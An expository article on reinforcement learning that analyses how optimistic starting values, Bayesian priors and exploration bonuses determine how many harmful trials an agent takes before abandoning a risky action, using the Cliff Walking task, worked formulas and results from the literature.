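# How optimistic starting beliefs affect the unlearning of risky actions in reinforcement learning

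## What it means for an agent to unlearn a risky action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more total reward. It needs an initial estimate of each action's value, and programmers often set these estimates too high on purpose. Untried actions then look better than those the agent has already tried, so it tries everything.

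An agent with inflated starting estimates tries harmful actions along with the rest, and it gives up a harmful action only after bad outcomes have pulled the estimate down. Outside a simulator, each of those outcomes is a real event, such as a damaged robot or lost money. The number of bad outcomes needed depends on the size of the overestimate, how firmly the agent holds it, the agent's learning rule, how often the harm occurs, and whether the harm is reversible.

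### A short path and a long one

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with *Cliff Walking*, a practice task in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium. The task is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right one. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses one point for each ordinary step and 100 for stepping onto the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. In an optional slippery mode, the agent sometimes moves sideways to the direction it chose.

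The agent's position is the state, the four moves are its actions, and the points are its rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, distinguishes reward, which measures what is good immediately, from value, which measures what is good in the long run. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values and keep revising those estimates. An action value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a given state.

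A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it exploits what it has learned so far. Trying any other action is called exploration. Pure exploitation works badly. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy agent on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, and it found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again.

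The trip takes 13 steps along the cliff edge and 17 along the top row, so the edge is better by four points when the ground is dry. Suppose the edge is slippery, and the agent falls on one in ten trips along it. For simplicity, assume that the agent picks one of the two routes at the start of each trip, that each fall subtracts 100 points (ignoring the steps the agent has to repeat), and that the long route is always dry. The edge then averages −23 points and the long route −17.

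Taking the edge is now a risky action, meaning that it can cause harm and its true average value is lower than that of an available safe action. An agent unlearns a risky action when experience lowers the action's estimated value until the agent stops choosing it. This definition of a risky action excludes actions that can cause harm but earn the most reward on average. The agent would not earn more reward by dropping those actions, and the fault lies with whoever designed the reward.

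The agent stops taking the edge once its estimate for the edge drops below its estimate for the long route, whether or not either estimate is accurate. Low starting estimates therefore don't guarantee safety, because a low estimate for the safe route can keep the agent taking the risky one. Suppose both routes start at −50, and the first trip happens to go along the edge and stays dry. The result, −13, is better than −50, so a greedy agent takes the edge again. The edge's true average of −23 is also better than −50, so the agent may never try the long route.

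In machine learning, "unlearning" usually means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model, for instance because someone has asked a company to delete their records. The agent beside the cliff instead unlearns a risky action by adding new experience of falling, without deleting anything.

### Three places for the optimism

The simplest way to make an agent optimistic is optimistic initialisation, which *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) defines as starting the value estimates above their likely true values. In the ten-action problems, the true values cluster around zero with a standard deviation of one, and Sutton and Barto start every estimate at +5. Whatever the agent tries first gives a reward below +5, so it switches to another action, and even a greedy agent samples every action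 several times. What counts as optimistic depends on the scale of the rewards. In the cliff task, every reward is negative, so starting every estimate at zero is already optimistic.

The size of the starting estimate can matter a great deal. Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, modified an existing algorithm whose estimates start at twice the largest total reward possible in the task, a value its designers chose to secure a mathematical guarantee. They halved the starting value and changed nothing else. The halved value was still optimistic, since it assumed the maximum reward at every step. In one test task, where a single wrong action leaves the agent in a low-reward state until the episode ends, the score rose from 9.5% to 47.4%, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the best possible policy. The margins of error are wide (11 and 17 points, over 20 runs), but the ranges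 do not overlap. In a second task, the score rose from 21.8% to 47.0%.

Some agents also learn a model of the environment, which predicts where each action leads and what reward it brings, and they use it to plan. A high starting value does little for such an agent. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) points out that each round of planning recomputes the values from the model and gradually removes the initial boost, even if the agent has taken no new steps. The solution is to put the optimism into the model, as an algorithm called R-max does. According to *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable*, the R-max model assigns the highest possible reward to every action that the agent has not yet tried often enough. In Szita and Lőrincz's version, the model predicts that every untried action leads to an imaginary "Garden of Eden" state that gives the maximum reward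 forever, and only real visits can weaken that prediction.

An agent's optimism can also take the form of a prior, a starting probability distribution over possible worlds. The prior might cover a world where the edge is dry, one where the agent slips on one trip in ten, and one where it slips on every other trip. It is optimistic if it puts too much weight on the dry world. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights from experience, which gives the posterior. Unlike a single number, a distribution also records how much evidence it would take to change the estimate. *Greedy Strategies*, part of the survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes giving actions strongly optimistic priors so that "strong negative evidence is needed" to rule one out. This is a sensible way to give a good action a fair trial, but if the action is the cliff edge, the strong negative evidence consists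 of falls.

Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the posterior and takes the action that is best in it. The draw can be pessimistic as easily as optimistic, so using a distribution does not by itself make an agent optimistic. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) lists several ways researchers have added optimism. Some tilt the posterior towards worlds with larger predicted rewards, some draw several candidate worlds and use the most favourable, and others cut off the pessimistic draws or start with an optimistic prior.

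The last place optimism can enter is a bonus that the agent adds while it learns. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic method, in which the agent scores each action by its average reward so far plus a measure of how uncertain that average is, then takes the action with the highest score. The average itself can be free of optimism. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and in many versions it grows again when the agent stops trying it. One common formula makes the bonus proportional to √(ln *t* / *N*), where *t* counts all the agent's choices so far and *N* counts its choices of this one action. If the agent avoids the cliff edge, *N* stays the same while *t* rises, so the bonus eventually grows large enough that the agent tries the edge again. An optimistic starting value has no such effect once it has worn off.

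The three forms overlap. Szita and Lőrincz show that their Garden of Eden model is equivalent to a bonus of (*V*max − *Q*) / *N*, where *V*max is the value of the imaginary paradise and *Q* is the current action value. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives settings under which a bonus will, with high probability, make an action's value optimistic before the agent first tries it, as a high starting value does.

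Optimism began as a way to find good actions sooner. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits the general principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. Sutton and Barto trace optimistic starting values in reinforcement learning to a 1996 paper by Sutton, and call the technique "a simple trick" that can work well when the task does not change. Szita and Lőrincz worried that estimates that start too high take a long time to correct.

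### Wrong about reward, wrong about danger

An agent can misjudge the cliff by overestimating the reward for walking along the edge without slipping, or by underestimating the chance of slipping. Ordinary reinforcement learning combines both errors in one action value, so the agent can't tell from that value which error it has made. An estimate of −15 for the edge could come from the right trip length and a 2% chance of slipping, or from the right chance of slipping, 10%, and a trip wrongly counted as five steps. One trip without a fall is enough to reveal the wrong trip length. An underestimated chance of slipping is harder to correct, because every trip without a fall seems to confirm it and only falls are evidence against it. Some methods therefore track harm in a separate safety signal with its own limit, so that the agent can be optimistic about reward and still be cautious about danger.

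When an agent learns from a single signal, the optimism that helps it find rewards also prolongs harm. Machado and colleagues compared an ordinary learning agent with an optimistic one on two Atari games, averaging 30 runs. Optimism sped up learning in *Freeway*, where a chicken scores by crossing a busy road. In *Private Eye*, where enemies take away points, they describe the optimistic agent as "much more reckless" because it took much longer to learn that a state was bad. Yet with a larger step size (the share of the gap between estimate and outcome that one update closes), the optimistic agent also found rewards of a size the ordinary one never encountered. Two games are limited evidence of how often this happens, but the recklessness is hard to call a mere defect, since the exploration that lost the agent points in *Private Eye* also led to its largest rewards.

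It also matters whether the harm happens during training or afterwards. Sutton and Barto ran the cliff task on dry ground with two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, and both agents made a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learned values for the route along the edge, which is the best route for an agent that makes no random moves, but its random moves sometimes took it over the cliff during training. Sarsa took the random moves into account, learned the roundabout route and collected more reward during training. Q-learning is therefore the better choice here for training in a simulator and then switching the randomness off, while Sarsa is better for an agent that has to learn on a real cliff.

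The same distinction applies on slippery ground, between failing to unlearn the route along the edge and falling while unlearning it. A policy that still takes that route when training ends will continue to cause harm. An agent that has stopped taking it may have a faultless policy, even if it fell many times during training.

### The loop and its assumptions

An agent that overestimates the value of a risky action unlearns it by trying it, receiving less reward than it estimated, and lowering its estimate, repeating this until it stops choosing the action. Sutton and Barto call the agent "disappointed", which means only that the reward was lower than the estimate.

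A greedy agent might start by valuing both routes at zero, then value each route at the plain average of its returns so far. On its first trip, it takes the edge without falling and gets −13. The long route is still valued at zero, so the agent tries that next and gets −17. The edge now has the higher value, so the agent keeps taking it until it falls. If the first fall comes on the tenth edge trip, the edge's average drops from −13 to −23 and the agent switches to the long route permanently. The first edge trip had already removed the starting overestimate of that route. The agent took the edge nine more times because it happened not to fall on the early trips, which created a new overestimate.

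The loop ended well because the example grants four things, and real tasks can withhold any of them.

After a fall, Gymnasium returns the agent to the start, so the agent can use what it learned on later trips. If the fall were a trap, meaning a situation from which the agent cannot recover, the agent would never get to use its revised estimate.

The 100-point penalty represents the harm of a fall in the agent's reward. If the programmer had left it out, a fall would only make the agent repeat some steps, and the route along the edge would still earn more reward on average than the long route. The agent would keep falling indefinitely, and this would be the correct behavior under the reward it was given.

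Unlearning depends on how often the harm occurs. If the agent falls on one in ten edge trips, it has about a 7% chance of completing 25 of them without a fall. After such a run, one fall no longer brings the average below −17, so the agent needs at least a second fall before it changes route. When harm is rarer, unlearning takes even longer, and training may end before the first accident.

An agent that stores its estimates in a table keeps its low estimate of a risky action after it stops taking that action. The table holds a separate number for each action in each state, and in the simple case above that number changes only when the agent takes the action again. Large problems need a neural network instead, which computes all its estimates from shared weights, so training on one situation can change the estimate for another. If the estimate for walking along the cliff drifts back up after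 the agent has stopped walking there, the agent has no new falls to correct it.

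## How fast a high starting value wears off

An agent with a fixed step size closes the same fraction of the gap between its estimate and the latest outcome each time it tries an action. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that always pays 1 and a risky action that always pays −1. It starts with the correct value for the safe action but values the risky action at 5, which is 6 points too high. With a step size of 0.1, the first trial of the risky action cuts the overestimate to 5.4 points, and the second cuts it to 4.86.

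Each update moves the estimate *Q* to *Q* + *a*(*r* − *Q*), where *a* is the step size and *r* is the payoff. The distance between the estimate and *r* therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − *a* each time. After *n* trials from a starting value of *Q*₀, the estimate is

*r* + (1 − *a*)ⁿ (*Q*₀ − *r*).

In the example, the estimate after n harmful trials is −1 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ. It equals 1.09 after 10 trials and 0.88 after 11, so the agent gives up the risky action after 11 harmful trials. If the estimate starts at 50, the agent needs 31 harmful trials. The initial overestimate is then 8.5 times as large, but the number of harmful trials less than triples, because each trial removes a fixed percentage of the remaining overestimate.

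If the safe action is worth *s*, the agent gives up the risky one once *n* exceeds

ln[(*Q*₀ − *r*) / (*s* − *r*)] / −ln(1 − *a*).

The number of trials grows with the logarithm of the overestimate. At a step size of 0.1, doubling the overestimate adds between six and seven trials, however large it already is. The step size matters more, as the number of harmful trials in the same example shows:

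| Starting value | Step size 0.5 | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 110 |
| 50 | 5 | 31 | 323 |
| 500 | 8 | 53 | 550 |

Raising the starting value a hundredfold, from 5 to 500, adds 42 trials at a step size of 0.1. Cutting the step size to 0.01 adds 99 trials even at the lowest starting value. Programmers have good reason to choose small steps, because real rewards are noisy and a large step makes the estimate jump with every outcome, but small steps also make the agent slower to respond to harm.

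The agent drops a very bad action sooner than a slightly bad one. If the risky action's reward is −10 instead of −1, an agent with a starting value of 5 gives it up after 3 trials, and a single outcome below −35 would make it give up after one. If the reward is 0.9, the agent needs 36 trials. The worse actions still lose more in total. Compared with always taking the safe action, the agent loses 33 points when the reward is −10, 22 when it is −1 and 3.6 when it is 0.9.

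### When the safe action starts high as well

Programmers usually start every estimate high, since they don't know in advance which actions are safe. Suppose both actions start at 5 and the agent tries the risky one first. The agent switches back and forth, because trying an action lowers its estimate and makes the other look better. It again takes the risky action 11 times, on trials 1, 4, 7, 9, 12, 16, 19, 23, 28, 34 and 47. If both start at 50, it takes the risky action 31 times, the last on trial 86.

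The number stays the same because the safe action's estimate falls towards 1 but never below it. As long as the risky action's estimate is above 1, the safe estimate will eventually drop beneath it and the agent will go back to the risky action. The agent stops taking the risky action for good only when the risky estimate falls below 1, as before.

Between trials 34 and 47, the agent chooses the safe action twelve times in a row, and an observer could easily conclude that it has unlearned the risky one. A low starting value for the safe action is worse than a high one. If the safe action starts at 0 and the risky one at 5, the agent takes the risky action 18 times before it first tries the safe one.

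These counts assume that the payoffs never vary. With a fixed step size, the estimate of a noisy action never settles, because recent rewards keep moving it. If the safe action's payoff varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, its estimate will keep fluctuating by about 0.23 in either direction. It will sometimes drop below 0.88, and the agent will then try the risky action a twelfth time. Each further try lowers the risky action's estimate, so later tries become rarer.

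### Plain averaging

An agent can instead value each action at the plain average of its payoffs. This is the same update with a step size of 1/*n* on the *n*th trial. The first step size is therefore 1, and the first payoff replaces the starting value completely. In the example, the agent drops the risky action after one trial, whether it started at 5 or at 5 million. (This changes if the average counts the starting value as one or more imagined observations, as a Bayesian prior does.)

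With plain averaging, a high starting value guarantees only one trial of each action. When payoffs are noisy, one trial is often too few for a greedy agent to recognise the best action. A fixed step size keeps the estimates high for longer, so the agent samples each action several times before it settles on one.

Sutton and Barto tested optimistic starting values by giving a greedy agent starting values of +5 on their ten-action problems and comparing it with an agent that started at zero and chose at random one time in ten. Both agents used a fixed step size of 0.1, and the results are averages over 2,000 problems. The optimistic agent chose the best action less often at first, because it was still exploring, but more often later on. The best of the ten actions is worth about 1.5 on average. Ignoring noise, the estimate for an action worth 0 falls by 10% with each trial, so it takes 12 trials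 to drop from 5 to below 1.5. The agent therefore tries the nine inferior actions roughly 100 times in total during each run of 1,000 choices.

The optimistic agent's curve has an early spike. After ten choices the agent has tried every action once, so its eleventh choice is the action that gave the highest reward, which is often the best one. But even a good reward is well below an estimate of nearly 5, so the estimate drops again and the agent switches to another action.

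Averaging responds slowly when an action becomes harmful later. Suppose an action gives a reward of 5 for a hundred trials and then starts to give −1, while the safe action still gives 1. An agent with a fixed step size of 0.1 abandons the action after 11 bad trials, the same number as if 5 had been the starting value. The averaging agent needs 201, because each of the hundred earlier rewards still counts as much as each new one. Sutton and Barto include an exercise with a step size that avoids both problems. It begins at 1, which erases the starting value, and then declines towards a fixed level, so recent outcomes always count for more than old ones.

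### Optimism about later states

In the examples above, the agent acts, receives a payoff and starts again. In most tasks, an action also takes the agent to a new state, where it can earn further rewards. Q-learning uses the highest action value it has stored for the new state as its estimate of these later rewards. Each update moves the value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus this estimate. If all the stored values started too high, some of the excess passes back to the value of the action that led to that state.

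Suppose the risky action still gives a reward of −1, but now leads to a second state whose only action gives no reward and ends the episode. The risky action's true value is still −1. If every estimate except the safe action's starts at 5, the first trial moves the risky estimate towards −1 + 5 = 4 instead of −1. The agent now needs 21 harmful trials instead of 11. With a third state it needs 31, and with a fourth 42. Each extra state adds about ten trials, which is 1 divided by the step size.

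The delay is much longer if the second state offers many actions. Q-learning uses the highest action value in that state, so a single untried action keeps the state's value at 5. If the second state has ten actions that all give zero reward, at least one is still untried on each of the first ten visits, and each of those trials of the risky action moves its estimate towards 4. After ten losses in a row, the estimate has dropped from 5 to only 4.35, compared with 1.09 without the second state. The agent gives up the risky action after 102 trials.

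A bad outcome can even raise the estimate. If the estimate has dropped to 2, the action may then lead to a state the agent has never visited, which still has a value of 5. The agent loses a point, but the update raises its estimate from 2 to 2.2. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, notes that when rewards are delayed, an agent's early estimates may not be a random sample of what an action is worth, so the agent can't treat them like repeated pulls of one slot machine.

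Designers often want this backward flow because it leads the agent through unrewarding states to places it has not explored. The agent cannot tell whether a loss along the way will lead to something good until it explores further. It therefore has to explore the states that follow a risky action before it can value the action correctly, and it takes a loss on each visit.

### Starting values high enough for a guarantee

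In *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* (2001), Even-Dar and Mansour proved that a greedy agent can reach a near-optimal policy without any random exploration if its starting values are high enough. They assumed that rewards lie between zero and a known maximum and that later rewards count for less than immediate ones, so no policy can earn more than some total, *V*max.

Starting every estimate at *V*max is already optimistic, but it may not be enough. A few unlucky outcomes could push a good action below its rivals before the agent has sampled it properly. Even-Dar and Mansour therefore start every estimate at

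*V*max / [(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*T)],

where *a*₁ to *a*T are the step sizes of the action's first *T* trials. The product in the denominator is the share of the starting value that remains after *T* updates. Dividing by it ensures that the estimate is still at least *V*max after *T* trials, even if every one of them paid nothing. They set *T* so high that, with high probability, noise can no longer make the agent underestimate an action by more than a small permitted error.

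The decay formula implies that, with a fixed step size, the starting value needed to keep an estimate above *V*max grows exponentially with the number of trials. At a step size of 0.1, it is 2.9 times *V*max for 10 trials, 194 times for 50, and about 37,600 times for 100. The proof itself, however, needs step sizes that shrink over time. If the first step size is 1, as in plain averaging, the first update erases the starting value, so no starting value is high enough.

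The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to optimal from some point onwards. It does not limit the harm before that point, and the method makes some of that harm hard to avoid. A risky action's estimate stays at or above *V*max, the highest value any action can truly have, for the action's first *T* trials. So if the agent keeps returning to a state, it will keep going back to the risky action there until it has tried it about *T* times. Severe harm doesn't shorten the process as it did in the earlier example, because the starting value is high enough to keep the estimate at or above *V*max even if the first *T* trials all have the worst possible outcome. Even-Dar and Mansour also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out traps.

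The theorem's starting values are often impractical. Guei, Chen and Wu (2021), in *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048*, applied optimistic starting values to 2048, a puzzle game in which the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger ones. The highest possible score is so large that starting there "wastes too much time", so they tried starting values between 0 and 640,000 and trained each agent on 100 million games.

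The larger of the two agents estimated values by adding entries from eight lookup tables. With a starting value of 0, it averaged about 309,000 points and never built the 32,768 tile. With 160,000, it averaged 369,000 and built that tile in 22% of games. With 640,000, the average fell back to 339,000, and the estimates had not settled when training ended. The smaller agent, trained in the same way, gained almost nothing from optimism and scored lowest with the highest starting value.

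Their training schedule probably made the largest overestimates harder to remove. The step size was 0.1 for the first half of training, then 0.01, and 0.001 for the last quarter. By the decay formula, any overestimate left at the halfway point wears off about ten times more slowly than before, and about a hundred times more slowly in the last quarter. Reducing the step size on a fixed schedule may therefore preserve optimism that the agent would otherwise have lost.

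### A step size that discards the starting value

Seventeen years after Even-Dar and Mansour's proof, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, analysed a version of Q-learning that keeps almost none of its starting value. They consider episodes of *H* steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Every estimate starts at *H*, the most that an episode can pay. When the agent takes an action for the *t*th time in a given state and at a given step of the episode, the step size is

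(*H* + 1) / (*H* + *t*).

The step size equals 1 when *t* is 1, so the first visit erases the action's own starting value, as in plain averaging. After that, the step size shrinks more slowly than it would in plain averaging. In episodes of ten steps, it is 0.55 on the tenth visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for a plain average.

A plain average gives every past update the same weight, including updates made when the agent still overestimated the value of the next state. The step size of Jin and colleagues declines more slowly, so only about the most recent 1/*H* of the visits have much weight, and the agent forgets the outdated, optimistic values it learned from later states.

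In the example with ten untried actions in the second state, each of those actions drops to its true value of 0 after one trial under either rule. Each of the first ten updates of the risky action therefore uses a total of 4, and each later update uses −1. The risky action's estimated value falls below 1 after 26 trials with a plain average, and after 14 with the rule of Jin and colleagues, with *H* = 2 and no bonus.

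The gap widens in longer episodes, because errors pass back through every step. Jin and colleagues show that under their rule, each step of an *H*-step episode can multiply the error by at most 1 + 1/*H*, so the total factor is less than 2.72 however long the episode is. Earlier analyses that used plain averaging needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with *H*. A step size of 1/√*t* would discount old estimates even faster, but it would make the estimates depend too much on the last few episodes and therefore on chance.

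The agent remains optimistic after the first visit because each update also adds an exploration bonus, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*. How soon the agent gives up a risky action then depends mainly on the bonus. The starting values still have some influence, because the update for an action uses the starting values of any unvisited states it leads to.

Some algorithms restore the starting value on purpose. RandomizedQ, the algorithm that Miskala-Dinç and Prins modified, periodically resets some of its estimates to their starting values, partly to discard outdated data and partly to keep the agent optimistic. A reset also erases what the agent had learned about harmful actions through those estimates, so it may have to unlearn the same action more than once.

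### Experiments that vary the starting value

A limited search found no experiment, on the cliff task or any other, that varies the starting values and counts the harmful actions that follow. The closest comparisons measure reward or how efficiently the agent explores.

Machado and colleagues used only mild optimism for the agent that was slow to learn that a state in *Private Eye* was bad. Its starting value was equivalent to a single reward of the size it first came across, and they note that a more optimistic agent would assume such a reward at every step. They tested step sizes of 0.01 and 0.5. The agent has to cross many screens in this game, so optimism about later screens may have kept its estimates high after it lost points, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

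Low starting values can work better than optimistic ones if something else makes the agent explore. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies tasks in which the agent does not always see the rewards it earns. The paper's own method, which learns a second set of estimates alongside the action values, did better with starting values of −10 than with optimistic ones. This is probably because the agent has to guess the rewards it can't see, and its guesses can add to the overestimate from optimistic starting values. Four other methods did much worse when they started at −10, usually because their agents settled for small rewards close by. This suggests that lowering the starting values to prevent harm could also leave an agent with a poor policy, unless something else makes it explore.

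An agent can also be optimistic without anyone intending it. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) tests a method that gives the agent an extra reward for exploring that is never positive. The usual starting value of zero is then optimistic, as on the cliff task, and this might have explained the method's success. To check, the researchers also gave two competing methods high starting values. Both then explored grid mazes more efficiently but still did clearly worse than the new method.

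For the cliff task, Sutton and Barto reproduce a comparison that varies the step size but not the starting values. Ordinary Sarsa did well in the long run only with a small step size, which made its early results poor. A variant called Expected Sarsa, which averages over the moves the agent might make next, could use a step size of 1 without doing worse in the long run. The comparison reports only total reward per episode, so it does not show how much reward was lost to falls and how much to wasted steps.

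The decay formula gives a minimum number of falls for a greedy Q-learning agent on dry ground. Eleven moves lead over the cliff, one from the starting square and one from each of the ten squares along the edge, and the agent has to unlearn each separately. The true value of each move is −113, because a fall carries a 100-point penalty and returns the agent to the start, 13 steps from the goal. The best alternative is worth −13 at the starting square and −2 at the last square along the edge.

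With a step size of 0.1, the agent falls at least 12 times if all estimates start at 0, 50 times if they start at 50, and 189 times if they start at 500. The real numbers would be higher because the calculation assumes the value of the starting square is correct from the beginning. While that value is too high, each fall lowers the estimate by less.

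## Optimism held as a Bayesian prior

An agent with a fixed step size lowers an overestimate at the same rate whether the starting value was a guess or the product of long experience. A Bayesian agent also takes into account how much evidence its starting belief is worth. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. The chance of heads on the first toss is one half for both. One toss reveals how the second coin will always land, but it doesn't change the odds for the fair coin. Similarly, two priors with the same average can take very different numbers of bad outcomes to change.

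### Imagined observations

Many common priors work as if the agent had already seen some outcomes. The prior mean *m*₀ is the agent's average estimate before its first trial, and the prior strength *n*₀ is the number of imagined observations behind that estimate. After *n* trials of the risky action that each pay *r*, the estimate is

(*n*₀*m*₀ + *nr*) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

Suppose the agent follows this average belief and knows that the safe action pays *v*. It gives up the risky action when the estimate falls below *v*, which happens once

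*n* > *n*₀(*m*₀ − *v*) / (*v* − *r*).

In the earlier example, the safe action has a reward of 1 and the risky action has a reward of −1. With a prior strength of 10, a prior mean of 5 takes more than 20 harmful trials to unlearn, and a prior mean of 50 takes more than 245. The table lists the smallest whole number of trials that suffices.

| Prior mean | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
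|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 51 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 | 201 |
| 50 | 25 | 246 | 2,451 |

The number of harmful trials needed for unlearning grows in proportion to both the strength of the prior and the size of the overestimate, so a small overestimate can take more trials to unlearn than a large one if the prior is stronger. A prior mean of 2 with a strength of 100 takes 51 harmful trials to unlearn, about twice as many as a prior mean of 50 with a strength of 1.

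The imagined observations in a prior have the same weight as real ones. The averaging agent that earned 5 a hundred times before its action turned harmful needed 201 bad trials to unlearn it. An agent that starts with a prior mean of 5 and a strength of 100 also needs 201.

With a fixed step size of 0.1, an agent unlearned a starting value of 50 in 31 trials. The Bayesian agent with a prior strength *n*₀ of 10 needed 246, although its first update was almost as large. Its step size on the *n*th trial is 1/(*n*₀ + *n*), which starts at 1/11 and shrinks to 1/40 by the thirtieth trial.

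Multiplying both sides of the formula by *v* − *r* shows that the agent drops the risky action once its total loss, compared with taking the safe action, exceeds *n*₀(*m*₀ − *v*). This threshold is 40 points for a prior mean of 5 and a strength of 10, and it does not depend on how bad the risky action is. If the action pays −10, the agent drops it after 4 trials and a loss of 44 points. If it pays 0.9, the agent takes it 401 times and loses 40.1 points.

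The same threshold applies when payoffs vary. The agent keeps a running total of how far the risky action has fallen short of the safe one, and it switches when the total passes 40. Good outcomes reduce the total and postpone the switch. A single disaster can push the total far past 40, since nothing limits the size of the last outcome.

On the slippery cliff, the edge saves four points on a dry trip and a fall loses 100, so the edge is worth taking only if the agent falls on fewer than 4% of trips. Suppose the agent starts with a prior equivalent to 100 imagined trips, one of which ended in a fall. It then values the edge at −14, three points above the long route, so its threshold for giving up the edge is a net loss of 300 points relative to the long route. The true chance of a fall is 10%, so each real trip along the edge loses six points on average by the same measure. The agent needs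 about 57 trips to unlearn the edge, and falls between five and six times on average. It needs more than the 50 trips given by dividing 300 by six because the last fall usually takes the loss well past the threshold. With 1,000 imagined trips and ten imagined falls, the agent's first estimate is the same, but it falls more than 50 times.

### Priors over a few distinct worlds

The number of outcomes needed to change the agent's mind is proportional to the strength of its prior because the agent averages them. An agent that weighs a few distinct hypotheses about the world can change its mind much faster. Even if it is 99.99% sure that the edge is completely dry, one fall rules that hypothesis out, because the hypothesis gives a fall zero probability.

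A prior that allows for some danger takes longer to overturn. Suppose the agent considers only two possible worlds, a safer one where it falls on 1% of trips and a dangerous one where it falls on 10%. Each fall multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by ten, and each trip without a fall divides them by about 1.1. If the agent is in the dangerous world and its initial odds against that world are made a hundred times longer, it needs on average about 32 more trips, including about three falls, to overturn the prior. If the prior instead consisted of imagined trips, making it a hundred times stronger would multiply the number of falls by about a hundred.

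The faster correction depends on which fall rates the agent considers possible. An agent that considers only 0.1% and 1% will never conclude that the rate is 10%, however often it falls. It will become sure that the rate is 1% and keep taking the edge, because 1% is below the break-even rate.

### Three agents with the same prior

An agent's behavior depends on both its prior and the rule it uses to choose actions. The simplest Bayesian agent acts as if its average belief were true. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet, 2012) calls this agent EXPLOIT and uses it as a baseline. Thompson sampling chooses actions at random, taking each with the posterior probability that it is the best one. The Bayes-optimal planner works out how each possible outcome would change its later choices and counts that information as part of an action's value.

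Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky action gives either 3 every time or −1 every time, with a prior probability of 20% that it gives 3. The risky action's expected reward is then −0.2, so an agent that follows its average belief never tries it. Thompson sampling has a 20% chance of trying it at each choice until it has seen the reward once, which gives it an 89% chance of trying it within ten choices.

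The planner weighs the expected loss from trying the risky action against the value of what it could learn. On average, the trial yields 1.2 points less than the safe action. It has a 20% chance of revealing that the risky action is worth two points more than the safe one, an expected gain of 0.4 points for each remaining choice. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than three choices remain after it, so a planner with five or more choices tries the risky action immediately. If the action turns out to yield −1, the planner has accepted a harmful trial despite expecting the risky action to be worse on average. Its choice is optimal for total reward given the prior, but less cautious than that of an agent that ignores the value of information.

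*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) studies this planner in more detail. In its example, a traveller chooses between a short route through grass that may hide a snake, whose bite is painful but not deadly, and a longer route that avoids the grass. The traveller learns whether there was a snake only by walking through the grass. The prior consists of imagined good and bad trips, and later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. This discounting can represent uncertainty about how many choices remain. A traveller who chooses daily and expects another year of choices has a discount factor of about 0.997.

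The planner changes route at most once, from the grass to the detour, and only immediately after a bite. A good trip can never make the grass look worse, so a planner willing to enter before the trip is still willing after it. On the detour, it learns nothing more about the grass, so its belief stays the same and it never goes back. De Lara notes that the permanent switch depends on an unlimited horizon and an unchanging problem, while the rule of continuing after a good outcome holds more widely.

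An agent that follows its average belief is, in De Lara's words, "more prudent than the optimal" planner. Whenever the average belief favours the grass, the planner enters too, because it could walk through the grass on every later trip and earn that average, and the option of stopping can only add to this value. The planner may also keep entering for some time after the average belief favours avoiding the grass.

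If the grass is the worse route, the planner eventually gives it up. With more trips, its estimate approaches the true chance of a bite, so each further trip provides less information, while the disadvantage of taking the worse route stays the same. An unlucky series of bites can also make the planner abandon the grass when it is the better route, and the planner then permanently overestimates the danger. De Lara proves that this becomes less likely as bites become rarer.

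With the earlier payoffs, a prior mean of 5 and a strength of 10, the agent that follows its average belief takes the risky action 21 times. The planner takes it at least 21 times, and more if it expects to make many more choices. For Thompson sampling, the count also depends on how noisy the agent thinks the payoffs are. If it assumes a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped prior, it still has a 36% chance of choosing the risky action after 21 trials and about a 5% chance after 25. Over 1,000 choices, it takes the risky action about 30 times. Occasional later trials account for most of the difference.

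### What a wrong prior costs Thompson sampling

Much of the theory on wrong priors concerns Thompson sampling and measures regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved that with any prior, the average regret over *n* choices among *K* actions is at most 14√(*nK*) if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This average is taken over worlds drawn from the prior, so the result assumes the prior is right. If an agent gives 1% probability to worlds with a slippery edge, its falls in those worlds get only 1% of the weight in the average, even if the actual edge is slippery.

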